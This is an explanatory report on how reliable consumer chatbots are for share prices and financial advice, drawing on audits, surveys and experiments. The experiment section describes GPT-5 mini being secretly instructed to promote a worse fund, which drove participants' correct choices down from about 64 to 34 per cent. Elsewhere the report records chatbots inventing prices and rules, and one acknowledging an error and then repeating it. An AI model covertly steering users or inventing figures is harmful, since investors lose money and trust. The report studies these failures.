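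The researchers questioned the chatbot in three ways. A simple prompt let the chatbot choose its own method. A structured prompt gave it a formula with six parts, such as valuation, growth and recent news, and set the weight of each. More than half of the valuation part came from the price-earnings ratio, which is the share price divided by yearly profit per share. In the third version, a person went through the structured scores one by one and had the chatbot correct its mistakes. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk call this version "chain-of-thought reasoning", which usually means a model writing out its steps without help.

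Even the simple prompt was more demanding than most people's questions. It asked for a score for every share in the index, plus a table of formulas and raw values for one of them. Someone who just types "Which Spanish shares should I buy?" gives the chatbot fewer chances to make a mistake, and also sees less of the working in which a mistake might show up. (The structured prompt ended by promising a $1,000 tip for a better answer.)

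### What the chatbots got wrong

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sort the errors into four classes: finding data, interpreting it, calculating with it, and checking and explaining the result.

The first class includes all three kinds of wrong figure. One answer used a fabricated closing price of 18.40, which appeared nowhere in the available data. Another used the accounts of a similarly named company, Amadeus Fire, for Amadeus IT Group. A third combined earnings per share from 2025 with a share price from 2024.

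That last error can make a share look cheap after its price has risen. Suppose a share cost €10 in 2024 and costs €15 now, and the company earns €1 per share. The current price-earnings ratio is 15, but a chatbot using the old price will calculate 10. The structured formula gives a better score for a low ratio, so the share's score would be too high.

Some chatbots had the right figure but misread it, treating a low price-earnings ratio as a bad sign when the formula counts it as a good one. In one case, a chatbot read an article that called a company "overvalued" and turned this into a ratio of 22. In another case, a chatbot compared debts in dollars with a market value in euros.

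The calculation errors included a weighted score of 0.71 that should have been 0.56, and averages of two numbers that fell outside the range between them. A chatbot treated a company's missing earnings as zero. A chatbot also failed to calculate a relative strength index even though it had all the prices it needed.

In the fourth class, a chatbot gave every bank the same default score of 0.85. Another lowered a score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty" but used no method to calculate the change. One labeled its figure for a company's return on equity as wrong, gave the correct figure, and then kept using the wrong one.

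The paper gives no error rates. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk explain that a rate would depend heavily on the prompt, the model and chance. That is true of every chatbot test, but a count for these prompts in these months would still have been useful. The reviewers individually examined the 1,400 structured scores, which covered 35 shares, four chatbots and ten months. The trial shows that a public chatbot can invent a closing price, but not how often this happened.

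### What ten months of returns can show

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also calculated what an investor would have earned each month by buying the five shares with the highest scores and shorting the five with the lowest. Shorting means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The table shows the average monthly return above that of the index. The last row shows how often the chatbots correctly predicted whether a share would beat the index, across all 35 shares.

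| | Simple prompt | Structured prompt | Structured prompt with human correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | −0.72% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek | 0.69% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Gemini | 0.94% | 2.8% | 3.0% |
| Perplexity | 0.50% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Average | 0.35% | 2.24% | 3.04% |
| Correct predictions | 55.4% | 57.9% | 57.1% |

None of the results for the simple prompt is statistically significant, so luck could easily account for them. Ten months is a very short time to measure returns that varied by about five percentage points from month to month. Gemini's average of 0.94 per cent is compatible with a true long-run result between about 2 points a month below the index and about 4 points above it.

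The information ratio, which is the average monthly excess return divided by its standard deviation, was 0.06 for the simple prompt. Telling a ratio that small from zero would take (2 / 0.06)² months of data, or about 90 years. So the trial gives no reason to think that the simple prompt helps anyone pick shares, but it can't rule out a modest benefit or loss.

The results for the other prompts are harder to attribute to chance. With the structured prompt, Gemini and Perplexity beat the index by a statistically significant margin, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek didn't. With human correction, all four did, although DeepSeek's result was significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

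These six successes count for much less than six independent results, because all the chatbots chose from the same 35 shares, in the same ten months, using the same formula. If cheap, fast-growing companies happened to do well in Spain during that time, any chatbot that followed the formula would have made money. Each portfolio also held only ten shares, so a single company could greatly affect the result. If one of the five shares bought rises by 30 per cent in a month, it adds six percentage points to their average return.

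The trial didn't compare the chatbots with a spreadsheet that applied the same formula to correct data. That comparison would have shown how much of the return came from the formula and how much from the chatbots.

The monthly difference between 2.24 and 3.04 per cent may not be due only to the chatbots' mistakes, because the reviewers also brought their own knowledge of finance to the scores. The paper credits the result to people and chatbots working together. The review could also continue past the first trading day of the month, so although the reviewers relied only on information from before that day, they may have known how the shares had moved since. The proportion of correct predictions fell slightly after human correction, from 57.9 to 57.1 per cent.

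Accuracy also varied widely between months. With the structured prompt, ChatGPT was right about 12 of the 35 shares in its worst month and 25 in its best.

An excess return of 3.04 per cent a month would compound to about 43 per cent a year, far more than professional fund managers normally achieve. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk warn against relying on individual figures from a period as short as ten months. They don't mention trading costs, and few retail investors short shares, so hardly any chatbot users would have earned these returns even in that period.

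### Adding official filings

In another part of the trial, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk uploaded the documents each company had filed with the CNMV in the previous month, asked for a score based on them, and averaged it with the original score. This part covers only the other three chatbots because Gemini's free version couldn't read attachments when the trial began.

With the simple prompt, the monthly excess return rose from 0.35 to 1.02 per cent, and the share of correct predictions rose from 55.4 to 57.9 per cent. With the structured prompt, the return fell from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent, and with human correction it fell from 3.0 to 2.0 per cent.

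Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk blame DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents to the end. Their figures for ChatGPT and Perplexity alone only partly support this explanation. For these two, the filings raised the average return from about −0.1 to 1.8 per cent with the simple prompt and from 1.9 to 2.7 per cent with the structured one, but lowered it from about 3.25 to 2.9 per cent with human correction.

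Some of the improvement may come from averaging rather than from the filings, since the average of two imperfect scores tends to be better than either one if their errors differ. Asking each chatbot the original question twice and averaging the answers would have shown how large this effect was.

Filings also can't correct a wrong share price, because they don't contain the current one. For the price-earnings ratio above, they could have supplied the right earnings but not a newer price than the one from 2024. Even the earnings may be somewhat old, since companies typically publish annual and half-yearly reports a month or two after the period ends.

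### The four recommendations

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk advise users to make the chatbot show its inputs and calculations before its conclusion, require a source for every number and check that the source exists, have the answer checked in a second pass, and keep a knowledgeable person in charge throughout. Requiring and checking a source would have exposed the closing price of 18.40.

The trial tested human supervision as a package rather than testing each of the four measures. In one of its examples, a chatbot acknowledged its mistake and then repeated it, which raises doubts about the second pass, at least when the same chatbot does the checking. Simple arithmetic checks by a separate program seem more promising, since a program could easily reject an average that doesn't fall between the two figures being averaged.

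The last recommendation is hardest to follow for the people who most need it, because someone who needs a chatbot to explain a price-earnings ratio probably can't tell when it has misread one.

The reviewers' impression, which is plausible but not backed by counts, is that the chatbots improved during the trial. In April 2025 the chatbots had only recently become able to search the web. Later versions seemed to be better at arithmetic, invent fewer figures and state their assumptions more clearly, but all four classes of error still occurred in January 2026. Returns rose too, with DeepSeek's average excess return going from 0.64 to 3.2 per cent a month between the first and second parts of the trial. A few months is too short to show whether the model had improved or the market had become more favourable.

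### Saturn's benchmark

In September 2026, Saturn, a British technology company, reported that popular AI models make mistakes in 57 per cent of their answers to financial questions. Its report, *Artificial Authority* (2026), covers pensions, tax, debt and savings. Randall (2026) describes the study in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each, and left one retired model out of the 57 per cent figure.

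An answer passed only if it included every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn had listed for that question, so an entirely true answer could fail because of one omission. The table shows Randall's breakdown of the failures converted into shares of all answers, assuming that Saturn gave each failed answer a single reason.

| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
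| --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete in some way that the other categories don't cover | 37.1% | 21% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Used an outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 21% |

More than half of the failures were therefore omissions. About 25 per cent of all answers failed for other reasons, so the headline on Randall's article, that chatbots give wrong answers "most of the time", is true only if incomplete answers count as wrong.

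Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* describes models that advised people in debt to pay off the loans with the highest interest first. This order is the cheapest on paper, but the advice left out the risk of eviction or a visit from bailiffs for anyone who follows it and falls behind on rent or council tax. Other answers were false. Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have cost a saver £17,500, and Claude also invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans.

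Paid models failed 49 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for free ones. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61 per cent of the time, and the worst, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 18 per cent. Small gaps in the ranking mean little because a model that fails a question once will often fail it again. Each model gave 605 answers, but the effective sample is closer to 121. Grok 4.5, which failed 59 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna, which failed 58 per cent, are effectively tied.

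Saturn has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which stand to gain if people decide that a free chatbot can't replace an adviser. Its own specialists ran the test, and a longer list of required points would have made every model look worse. A human adviser replying in a few paragraphs might also leave something out. The errors are still real, but the 57 per cent figure depends on how Saturn marked the answers as well as on the answers themselves.

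### The Which? tests

Which?, a British consumer group, tested six tools in September 2025: ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, Perplexity and the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. It asked them 40 questions about money, law, health, diet, consumer rights and travel. Google produced an overview for only 28, so experts marked 228 answers. They judged accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which included whether an answer carried clear warnings. The combined scores ranged from 55 out of 100 for Meta AI to 71 for Perplexity, with ChatGPT on 64.

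One question was how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance for an ISA, a British account for tax-free saving and investing, was £20,000. Laughlin explains in *Can you trust AI?* that Which? made the mistake on purpose, and that each group of questions included one with an error or garbled wording. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't notice and gave advice on investing the full £25,000, which could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. Meta AI, which had the lowest overall score in the test, also suggested what to do with the other £5,000.

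The same thing could happen with a share price. If someone asks whether to buy a share "now that it's down to $40", a chatbot that accepts that price will base its advice on a number it never looked up. GPT-5 showed a similar weakness in Stanford HAI's audit of news questions.

In 2026, Which? ran a second test, entirely on personal finance. It put 15 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity and to Google's AI Overviews. Accuracy scores ranged from 58 per cent for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67 per cent for Gemini. The scores are averages of experts' marks out of 20, so Gemini's 67 per cent represents an average mark of about 13, not the share of its answers or facts that were correct.

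Several of the errors involved stale or fabricated information. Copilot and Google quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. When the testers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist and Copilot gave inaccurate rates. Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* describes ChatGPT recommending an account from Marcus, a savings brand of Goldman Sachs, at a rate well above the 3.75 per cent that Marcus was paying.

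Josh Wilson, the journalist who ran the second test, thinks chatbots struggle most with questions that need current information. He told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that a chatbot may find a month-old savings rate and fail to detect that it has changed. The chatbots did better on questions with stable answers, such as how equity release (borrowing against the value of a home) works.

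Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT gave different results in its own tests with search turned on. Both points are fair if the scores are meant to rank the chatbots. Perplexity came first in 2025 and joint last in 2026, but we can't know whether it got worse because the questions were different. Wilson calls the test a snapshot, but argues that if Which? could get bad answers to ordinary questions, so could anyone else. The small sample doesn't weaken that argument, because one bad answer is enough to support it.

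### A 12-question test from March 2025

*LLMs Still Cannot be Trusted for Financial Advice* (Mind Matters, 2025) reports a test of four public chatbots a year and a half before Saturn's benchmark. Gary Smith, an economist at Pomona College, and his co-authors Isaac Warshaw and Valentina Liberman asked each chatbot 12 questions between 25 and 27 March 2025. They gave one mark for a correct analysis with correct arithmetic, half a mark for a correct analysis with wrong arithmetic, and nothing for a wrong analysis. ChatGPT-4o scored 5 out of 12, DeepSeek-V2 scored 4, Grok 3 Beta scored 3 and Gemini 2 scored 1.5.

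One question was whether to buy a $999.99 television by paying $175.50 a month for a year. All four chatbots correctly calculated that the payments total $2,106. The annual interest rate is 166 per cent if the first payment is due after a month, and 213 per cent if it is due immediately. DeepSeek gave 110.6 per cent because it divided the extra cost by the full price, ignoring that the buyer owes less after each payment. Grok gave 187 per cent, which it said was "based on similar lease-to-own examples". If so, it is a mismatched figure taken from other people's contracts.

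ChatGPT answered that the rate was very high and "likely over 100%". Smith and his co-authors count this answer as flawed because ChatGPT didn't calculate the rate, but the answer was true and would probably have put a buyer off.

Some of the other errors were much cruder. For example, Grok added $3,700 and $200 and got $4,900. All four models are now old, and each was asked only 12 questions, so changing a couple of questions could have changed the ranking. The test is mainly useful as a record of mistakes chatbots made around the time the CNMV trial began.

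### An audit that checked prices

None of the published questions from the Saturn, Which? and Smith tests is about the price of a share. Hu and colleagues asked several consumer chatbots for prices, but they did so for FinSearchComp, a research benchmark with an answer key and a published method.

PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site, appears to have run the only consumer audit that checked prices. According to Raconteur, a business magazine, the site tested ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok and found that all of them gave some inaccurate share or cryptocurrency prices, with Gemini doing worst. The article doesn't give the number of prices, the size of the errors or when each price was checked. The time matters particularly for cryptocurrencies, which trade day and night, because a price can be correct when the chatbot finds it and wrong when the auditor checks it. Without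 these details, readers can't calculate an error rate or rely much on the ranking of the chatbots.

### How the marking rule changes the error rate

Suppose an auditor collects 100 answers, each of which should cover ten points. In 43 answers, all ten points are present and correct. Another 32 leave out one point but contain nothing false, and the remaining 25 get one point wrong. The proportions roughly match Saturn's, but the ten points and the single fault in each failed answer are invented to keep the example simple.

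| What the auditor counts | Reported error rate |
| --- | --- |
| Answers with anything missing or wrong | 57% |
| Answers with anything wrong | 25% |
| Points missing or wrong | 5.7% |
| Points wrong | 2.5% |

All four rates describe the same answers, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest, and an auditor could defend any of them. The first matters to a pension saver who needs to know about every deadline, while the last is more useful to someone who plans to check each figure separately.

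All-or-nothing marking also makes questions with many parts look harder than they are. A model that gets each point right 92 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will pass 43 per cent of ten-point questions but only 12 per cent of 25-point ones. These figures happen to match Saturn's pass rates for all questions and for hard ones, respectively. Saturn's hard questions combined several tax rules with precise figures, and they were probably harder in other ways too. But a model could handle each part of a hard question as well as each part of an easy one and still fail hard questions far more often.

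Averaging the audits' results would hide differences in what they measured. ChatGPT got 42 per cent of the available marks from Smith and his co-authors, 64 and 60 per cent from Which?, and a pass rate of 42 per cent from Saturn. The mean is 52 per cent, but it isn't the probability that any particular answer is right, because it combines marks for analysis, marks for clarity and a pass rate for complete answers, from different versions of ChatGPT and different questions.

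None of these numbers is a reliable estimate of how often chatbots give wrong share prices. That rate could be much higher than Saturn's 1.3 per cent for outdated rules, since a tax rule may last for years, while about 60 per cent of the correct answers in LiveSearch expired within a day. It could also be much lower than Saturn's 57 per cent, because a share price is a single number that many websites publish, and a chatbot can copy it without needing information about the user or having to add a warning.

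## Whether users act on the answers, and what it costs them

A wrong share price costs an investor money only if they act on it. How much they lose depends on the order they place and whether they see the real price first.

### A worked order

Suppose a chat assistant tells an investor that a share costs $80 and has a support level at $76, but the price is stale and the share now trades at $96. The investor orders 100 shares. To limit their losses, they also place a stop order at $76, an instruction to the broker to sell if the price falls that far.

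| | What the investor expects | What they get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per share | $80 | $96 |
| Cost of 100 shares | $8,000 | $9,600 |
| Loss per share if the stop order sells at $76 | $4 | $20 |
| Loss on 100 shares | $400 | $2,000 |
| Loss as a share of the purchase | 5% | 21% |

The investor pays an extra $1,600 but receives shares worth $9,600, so the extra isn't a loss. The stop order is the bigger problem. Someone who is prepared to lose $400 and wants to sell at $76 should buy only 20 shares at $96, and this investor has bought five times that number. They could lose more than $2,000, because the share may drop overnight and open well below $76.

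The wrong price also changes how often the investor's plan has to work to break even. Say they plan to take their profit at $100. Buying at $80, they would gain $20 per share or lose $4, so the plan would have to work one time in six. Buying at $96, they gain $4 or lose $20, so it has to work five times in six.

All this assumes a market order, which buys at whatever price sellers are asking. A limit order sets a maximum price. With a limit of $80, the order would go unfilled, and the investor would discover the mistake without losing money.

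The quoted price can also be too high. Suppose the share has fallen to $70, but the assistant tells someone who owns 100 shares that it is still $80. They want to sell only if the price drops to $76, so they place a sell stop at $76, above the market price. The broker's software may reject the order. If it doesn't, the shares sell immediately for about $7,000, $600 less than the investor expected in the worst case. If the price then recovers to $80, they have missed a gain of $1,000.

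Some investors use a stop-limit order, which also sets a minimum selling price. With the stop price and the minimum both at $76, the order wouldn't sell at $70. It would sell once the share climbed back to $76, although the investor wanted to sell only if the price was falling.

Most brokers show a price before the customer confirms an order, which gives the customer a chance to notice an error in the assistant's figure. Customers may miss that price more easily as they start to trade through the assistant itself. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, describes a programme from Scalable Capital that lets customers trade, analyse their portfolios and set up savings plans with a few prompts. Linking the assistant to the broker could also reduce the risk of a wrong price, if the assistant uses the link to get the broker's own quote.

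### How many investors ask

In July 2026 the polling company Opinium published a survey of British investors, carried out with the Investment Association, which represents fund managers. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), 54 per cent of the 836 retail investors in the survey had used AI to look up investment information, and 43 per cent said they would use it when deciding where to invest.

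Looking up information is a broad category that could include someone who once asked what a dividend is. Jones (2026), in *Half of investors have used AI for investment advice, finds poll*, calls the same thing "advice" in the headline and "guidance" in the text. Jones also reports that about six in ten investors would be comfortable letting AI choose their investments, but 43 per cent said they would use it when deciding, so some investors who are comfortable with the idea evidently don't plan to do it.

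Results from other surveys range from 13 to 55 per cent. Slashdot's *Experts Urge Caution About Using ChatGPT To Pick Stocks* reports the lowest figure, from the trading platform eToro. Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) covers a study by the fund company Fidelity International. For the United States, Fortune (2026) reports a Gallup poll, WNYC's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports a survey by the data company JD Power, and American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice* reports one by TD Bank. City AM's *Brits increasingly turning to ChatGPT for investment advice* covers a British survey by the research firm STRAT7.

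| Sponsor | People surveyed | What counted as use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinium and the Investment Association | 836 UK retail investors | Has used AI to look up investment information | 54% |
| Fidelity International | UK retail investors | Uses AI to help inform investment decisions | 23% |
| eToro | 11,000 retail investors worldwide | Uses AI tools to select shares | 13% |
| Gallup | US adults who had sought financial advice in the past year | Turned to AI for it | About 20% |
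| JD Power | 4,000 people | Used AI to help manage their finances in the past three months | 40% |
| TD Bank | 2,500 US consumers | Has asked a language model for financial advice | 55% |
| STRAT7 | 1,000 UK adults | Used AI for financial guidance in the past year | 55% |

In the three surveys of investors, the percentage falls as the question gets closer to an actual trade. The wording probably explains much of the gap between 54 and 13 per cent, but it can't explain all of it, because the samples and dates also differ. eToro's question is the most relevant of the seven to wrong share prices, because someone choosing shares is likely to need a price.

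TD Bank's figure rose from 10 to 55 per cent in one year. Use has grown, but a rise that large is hard to reconcile with Gallup's figure of one in five, especially as Gallup counted only people who had looked for advice.

The percentage of people who use AI may also overstate how much money is involved. In Fidelity's study, 36 per cent of investors aged 18 to 34 used AI for their decisions, compared with 5 per cent of those over 55, who generally have more to invest. STRAT7 reports that the average user had invested about £2,350, though not necessarily on a chatbot's advice.

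Investors use generative AI for tasks where a wrong figure could matter. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 retail investors, nearly half of whom already used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret financial or market data.

Taha Choukhmane, a finance professor who studies the quality of this advice, told MIT Sloan that very little is known about whether people act on it. In the Gallup poll, about three in ten US adults had at least some confidence in AI's expertise in managing money, and only 3 per cent had a great deal, so some users may check what they are told.

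### The claim that 19 per cent of Americans lost money

The most widely quoted figure on losses comes from Pearl.com, a company that sells access to human experts. In 2025 it surveyed 2,000 US adults, and 19 per cent said they had lost more than $100 by following financial advice from an AI chatbot, according to Live Science. The same share of all US adults would be roughly 50 million people.

The number doesn't fit well with another result in the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025), that 20 per cent of people had acted on financial advice from AI. If both percentages refer to all adults, 95 per cent of those who acted on the advice lost more than $100, which is very hard to believe.

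The 19 per cent may instead refer only to people who took the advice. The headline of Kessel (2025), *Nearly 1 in 5 People Who Took Financial Advice from AI Lost*, uses the figure that way, but the article applies it to all Americans. If the headline is right, just under 4 per cent of adults lost money, about a fifth of the share usually claimed.

Even with the right denominator, the poll wouldn't show how much wrong figures cost users. Respondents answered from memory, decided for themselves what counted as bad advice, and weren't asked how they had lost the money. The results would include a fine for a tax mistake, and might include a loss on a share that fell after the chatbot had described it accurately, but would leave out anyone who overpaid because of a stale price and never found out. Like Saturn, Pearl.com also benefits commercially if people believe that free AI advice costs users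 money.

Users can also be satisfied with the advice and still regret some of it. Fortune (2025) reported a survey of younger people who had used AI for financial advice, in which 80 per cent said it had helped but over half had made a bad decision.

In Pearl.com's poll, nearly one in three respondents also said they rarely double-check AI advice, according to InvestmentNews' *More Americans turning to AI for retirement advice, but experts urge caution*. This result is also self-reported, and it isn't limited to advice about prices.

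### An experiment with two index funds

Experiments can show more directly whether people follow a chatbot. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two imaginary funds that tracked the same index. They first decided how much of a 100-unit income to invest in each of six periods, and then saw the fees. Provider A charged 2 units on every contribution and 9 per cent of the final value, while Provider B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

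If someone invests x units per period, the provider takes β units each time and a fraction α at the end, and G is the growth of the index over the plan, the final value is:

final value = (x − β) × (1 − α) × G

G is the same for both funds, so the fund with the larger value of (x − β) × (1 − α) is better, whatever the market does.

| Units invested per period | Provider A | Provider B | Better choice |
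| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 | A |
| 100 | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

Provider A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units, and Provider B for anyone investing more. Financial advice is often hard to judge because a risky choice can suit one person and not another, but in this design one answer was wrong regardless of the investor's attitude to risk.

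Some participants chose alone, and others first chatted with GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers randomly told the model to promote one provider, without telling the participants. Without this instruction, the model picked the better fund in 99 per cent of 1,000 test runs. Other participants got advice from a person who earned £2.50 if the participant chose the promoted fund.

Without advice, 63.7 per cent chose the better fund. The table shows how that changed.

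| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the participant's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot had a large influence on participants' choices, whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one. Telling participants that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no detectable difference. The chatbot also influenced participants more than members of the public did. The difference between the chatbot and professionals was smaller and, when they promoted the worse fund, not statistically significant.

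The 3,700 participants often cited for the study include 1,400 who played the bank or the adviser. The other 2,300 chose a fund. The fall from 64 to 34 per cent is between two groups of about 300 each, which are still large enough to rule out chance.

Many of the people whom the chatbot misled would have chosen correctly without it. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7 per cent picked the better fund unaided, but only 48.4 per cent did after the neutral chatbot had promoted the worse one. They could see the fees and could have done the arithmetic. Most didn't question the chatbot at length, and the most common number of messages was one.

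They had very little reason to check, though. The index grew by an average of 18 per cent per period, and £1 was worth 400 units. By these figures, someone who invested all 100 units lost only about 6 pence on average by choosing the wrong fund, and no one could expect to lose more than about 9 pence. A person about to spend $9,600 might be much more careful.

The fall of about 30 points can't be used to estimate how many people would act on a wrong price, because the experiment tested deliberate steering. The chatbot had the right figures and was told to argue for a particular fund. An assistant with a stale share price has the wrong figure and usually no instruction to sell anything. It may still argue confidently, because its reasoning can be sensible for a share that costs $80. A share price is also easier to check, since the investor looks up one number instead of comparing two kinds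 of fee.

Greubel and colleagues tried to explain why the chatbot was more successful than people. Both mostly argued about fees, and their conversations had a similar number of messages. GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness on a scale from 1 to 9, and the AI's averaged 6.22 and the humans' 4.73. Differences in this score accounted for much of the gap in success. But the same model had written the AI's side of the conversations and may have rated its own style higher, although it wasn't told which conversations were the AI's.

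Three experiments with money at stake also suggest that investors are willing to follow a chatbot. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. They followed ChatGPT's more often, according to Greubel and colleagues.

*The Double-Edged Mind* (Damm, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 374 people that compared a chatbot with a search engine and with no extra source of information. People with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested. They could also prompt it to confirm what they wanted to believe. An investor who hopes that a share has become cheap may be especially unlikely to question a chatbot that quotes too low a price.

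### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Researchers have also used ChatGPT outages to study its effect on real markets. If investors trade less during an outage, some of them were probably using ChatGPT to make trading decisions.

Users do seem to act on the answers. *Generative AI and the stock market* (Chong, 2026) describes research by Lin Pengkai of Singapore Management University, who found that trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) compared five-minute periods during outages in 2023 and 2024 with matched periods when ChatGPT was working, using a sample of 2,340 US shares, and concluded that ChatGPT increases trading by retail investors.

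Outages aren't a perfect experiment, because they may be more likely when many people are online, and a wider internet failure could also affect brokers. The two results agree, but neither shows whether the answers people traded on were correct.

There is some evidence that users react to the quality of the answers. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 1.7 million questions about shares on a large Chinese AI platform. It reports that more accurate trading signals were associated with positive feedback and continued use. Use of the platform was also associated with more informed trading. Investors may have been learning from the chatbot, or they may have asked it more questions on days when more good information was available.

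### Baldinger's study of prompts and trades

The best evidence on what people do after a conversation comes from *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026). Valerie Baldinger, a doctoral student at New York University, obtained anonymised records from Mezzi, an American wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The records contain the investors' questions, the assistant's answers, and the trades and holdings in the investors' linked accounts. Baldinger worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor and has no financial interest in it.

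*Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) gives a fuller account of the results, though it isn't an outside assessment, because Arpit Gupta supervised the research. The data include 70,000 pairs of questions and answers. Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5 per cent of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18 per cent of its answers. When the investor hadn't mentioned a particular share, about 90 per cent of the assistant's buy recommendations were for funds.

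Within ten trading days, investors acted on 36 per cent of the answers that recommended a purchase. Some of them probably planned to buy anyway, so the assistant did not necessarily prompt every one of these trades. A price that was right during the conversation could easily be out of date by the time the investor placed the order.

Investors started using the assistant at different times, so Baldinger estimated its effect with staggered difference-in-differences. This method compares how purchases changed among investors who started at the same time with how they changed over the same period among investors who had not started yet. Suppose index funds rise from 33 to 43 per cent of purchases among new users, and from 33 to 35 per cent among the others. The estimated effect is 8 percentage points, because 2 of the 10 points would probably have happened without the assistant.

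Baldinger estimated that index funds' share of new purchases rose by 7.6 percentage points after investors began using the assistant. Gupta puts this at about 23 per cent of the average before adoption, which implies a rise from roughly 33 to 41 per cent. The change appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later.

The method assumes that the groups would have changed in the same way without the assistant. Gupta reports that the gap between them was not widening beforehand, which supports this assumption. But a person who decides to take investing more seriously might start using an assistant and buying index funds in the same month, and earlier trends wouldn't reveal that.

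A change to the assistant helps to answer this objection. In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote the hidden instructions that the model received with every question, to encourage it to name specific investments, and in January it reversed the change. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation to buy rose from 18 to 33 per cent, then fell to 6 per cent. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points, then fell by 8. The investors didn't choose the timing of the change, so a sudden interest in index funds is a less likely explanation. This evidence would be more convincing if the change hadn't fallen around the new year, when many Americans rearrange their investments for tax reasons.

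Baldinger also estimated the benefit. An investor who owns only a few shares takes avoidable risks, and could expect a higher return for the same level of risk by diversifying. This difference, the "return loss", fell by an average of 43 basis points (0.43 percentage points), or $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio. It fell by 101 basis points for less diversified portfolios. These are expected returns calculated from the investors' holdings, and actual profits may have differed.

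The average benefit doesn't rule out serious mistakes in individual answers. Some investors may have bought a share at a price they misunderstood while many others improved their portfolios. Diversification doesn't measure whether the prices in the answers were right.

### Why a general chatbot may have a different effect

Mezzi's assistant receives data about the investor's portfolio, so it can point out when the investor owns too much of one company. Gupta reports that people were much more likely to follow answers that drew on their own holdings. Other kinds of personal information had no detectable effect. Someone using an ordinary chatbot has to type in or upload their holdings, and may leave some out.

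People who link all their accounts to a wealth-management platform may also be more interested in long-term planning than people who open a chatbot to ask about one share.

The advice to buy index funds makes price errors less harmful too. Vanguard's VTI, a fund that covers almost the whole US stock market, received 54 per cent of the assistant's recommendations. An investor who buys such a fund every month for 30 years hardly needs to know today's price, unlike one who wants to buy an individual stock just above its support level.

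Studies of general chatbots have found that they recommend much less sensible portfolios. For *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily share recommendations from several language models. The models recommended undiversified portfolios of large companies whose shares had recently risen, and chose the companies mainly by how much media attention they received. The portfolios did not appear to earn statistically significant returns beyond what their style of investing would predict.

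This doesn't necessarily contradict Baldinger's results. Carlin and colleagues studied recommendations of shares, while Mezzi's users asked about many things, including retirement and tax. A model may recommend shares when asked to pick them, even if it would have suggested an index fund in reply to a more open question.

Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, in *Biased echoes*, asked for complete portfolios and still found higher risks than in a global index fund, including too much money in US companies and particular industries. But they used ChatGPT 3.5 and similarly old versions of Copilot and Gemini. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a newer test of four models, found that web search made portfolios more diversified but generally less personalised. So the same model may give different advice depending on whether it can search and what it knows about the user, and other assistants may not produce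 the gain of 43 basis points.

### Tracing a loss to a wrong price

Neither the surveys nor the experiments link a loss to a particular wrong share price. That would require the conversation, the market price at the time, and a record of the trade. The chatbot company has the conversation and the broker has the trade record, and usually only the investor can put them together. If the model answered from memory, the price also can't be traced to a source.

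The cost of a wrong price depends on what the investor would have done with the right one, which even complete records may not show. Suppose an investor bought 100 shares at $96 after the assistant had told them the price was $80, and the share then fell to $90. The wrong figure cost them $600 if they would otherwise have stayed away, but nothing if they would have bought at $96 anyway. They may not know which is true, especially after seeing the price fall.

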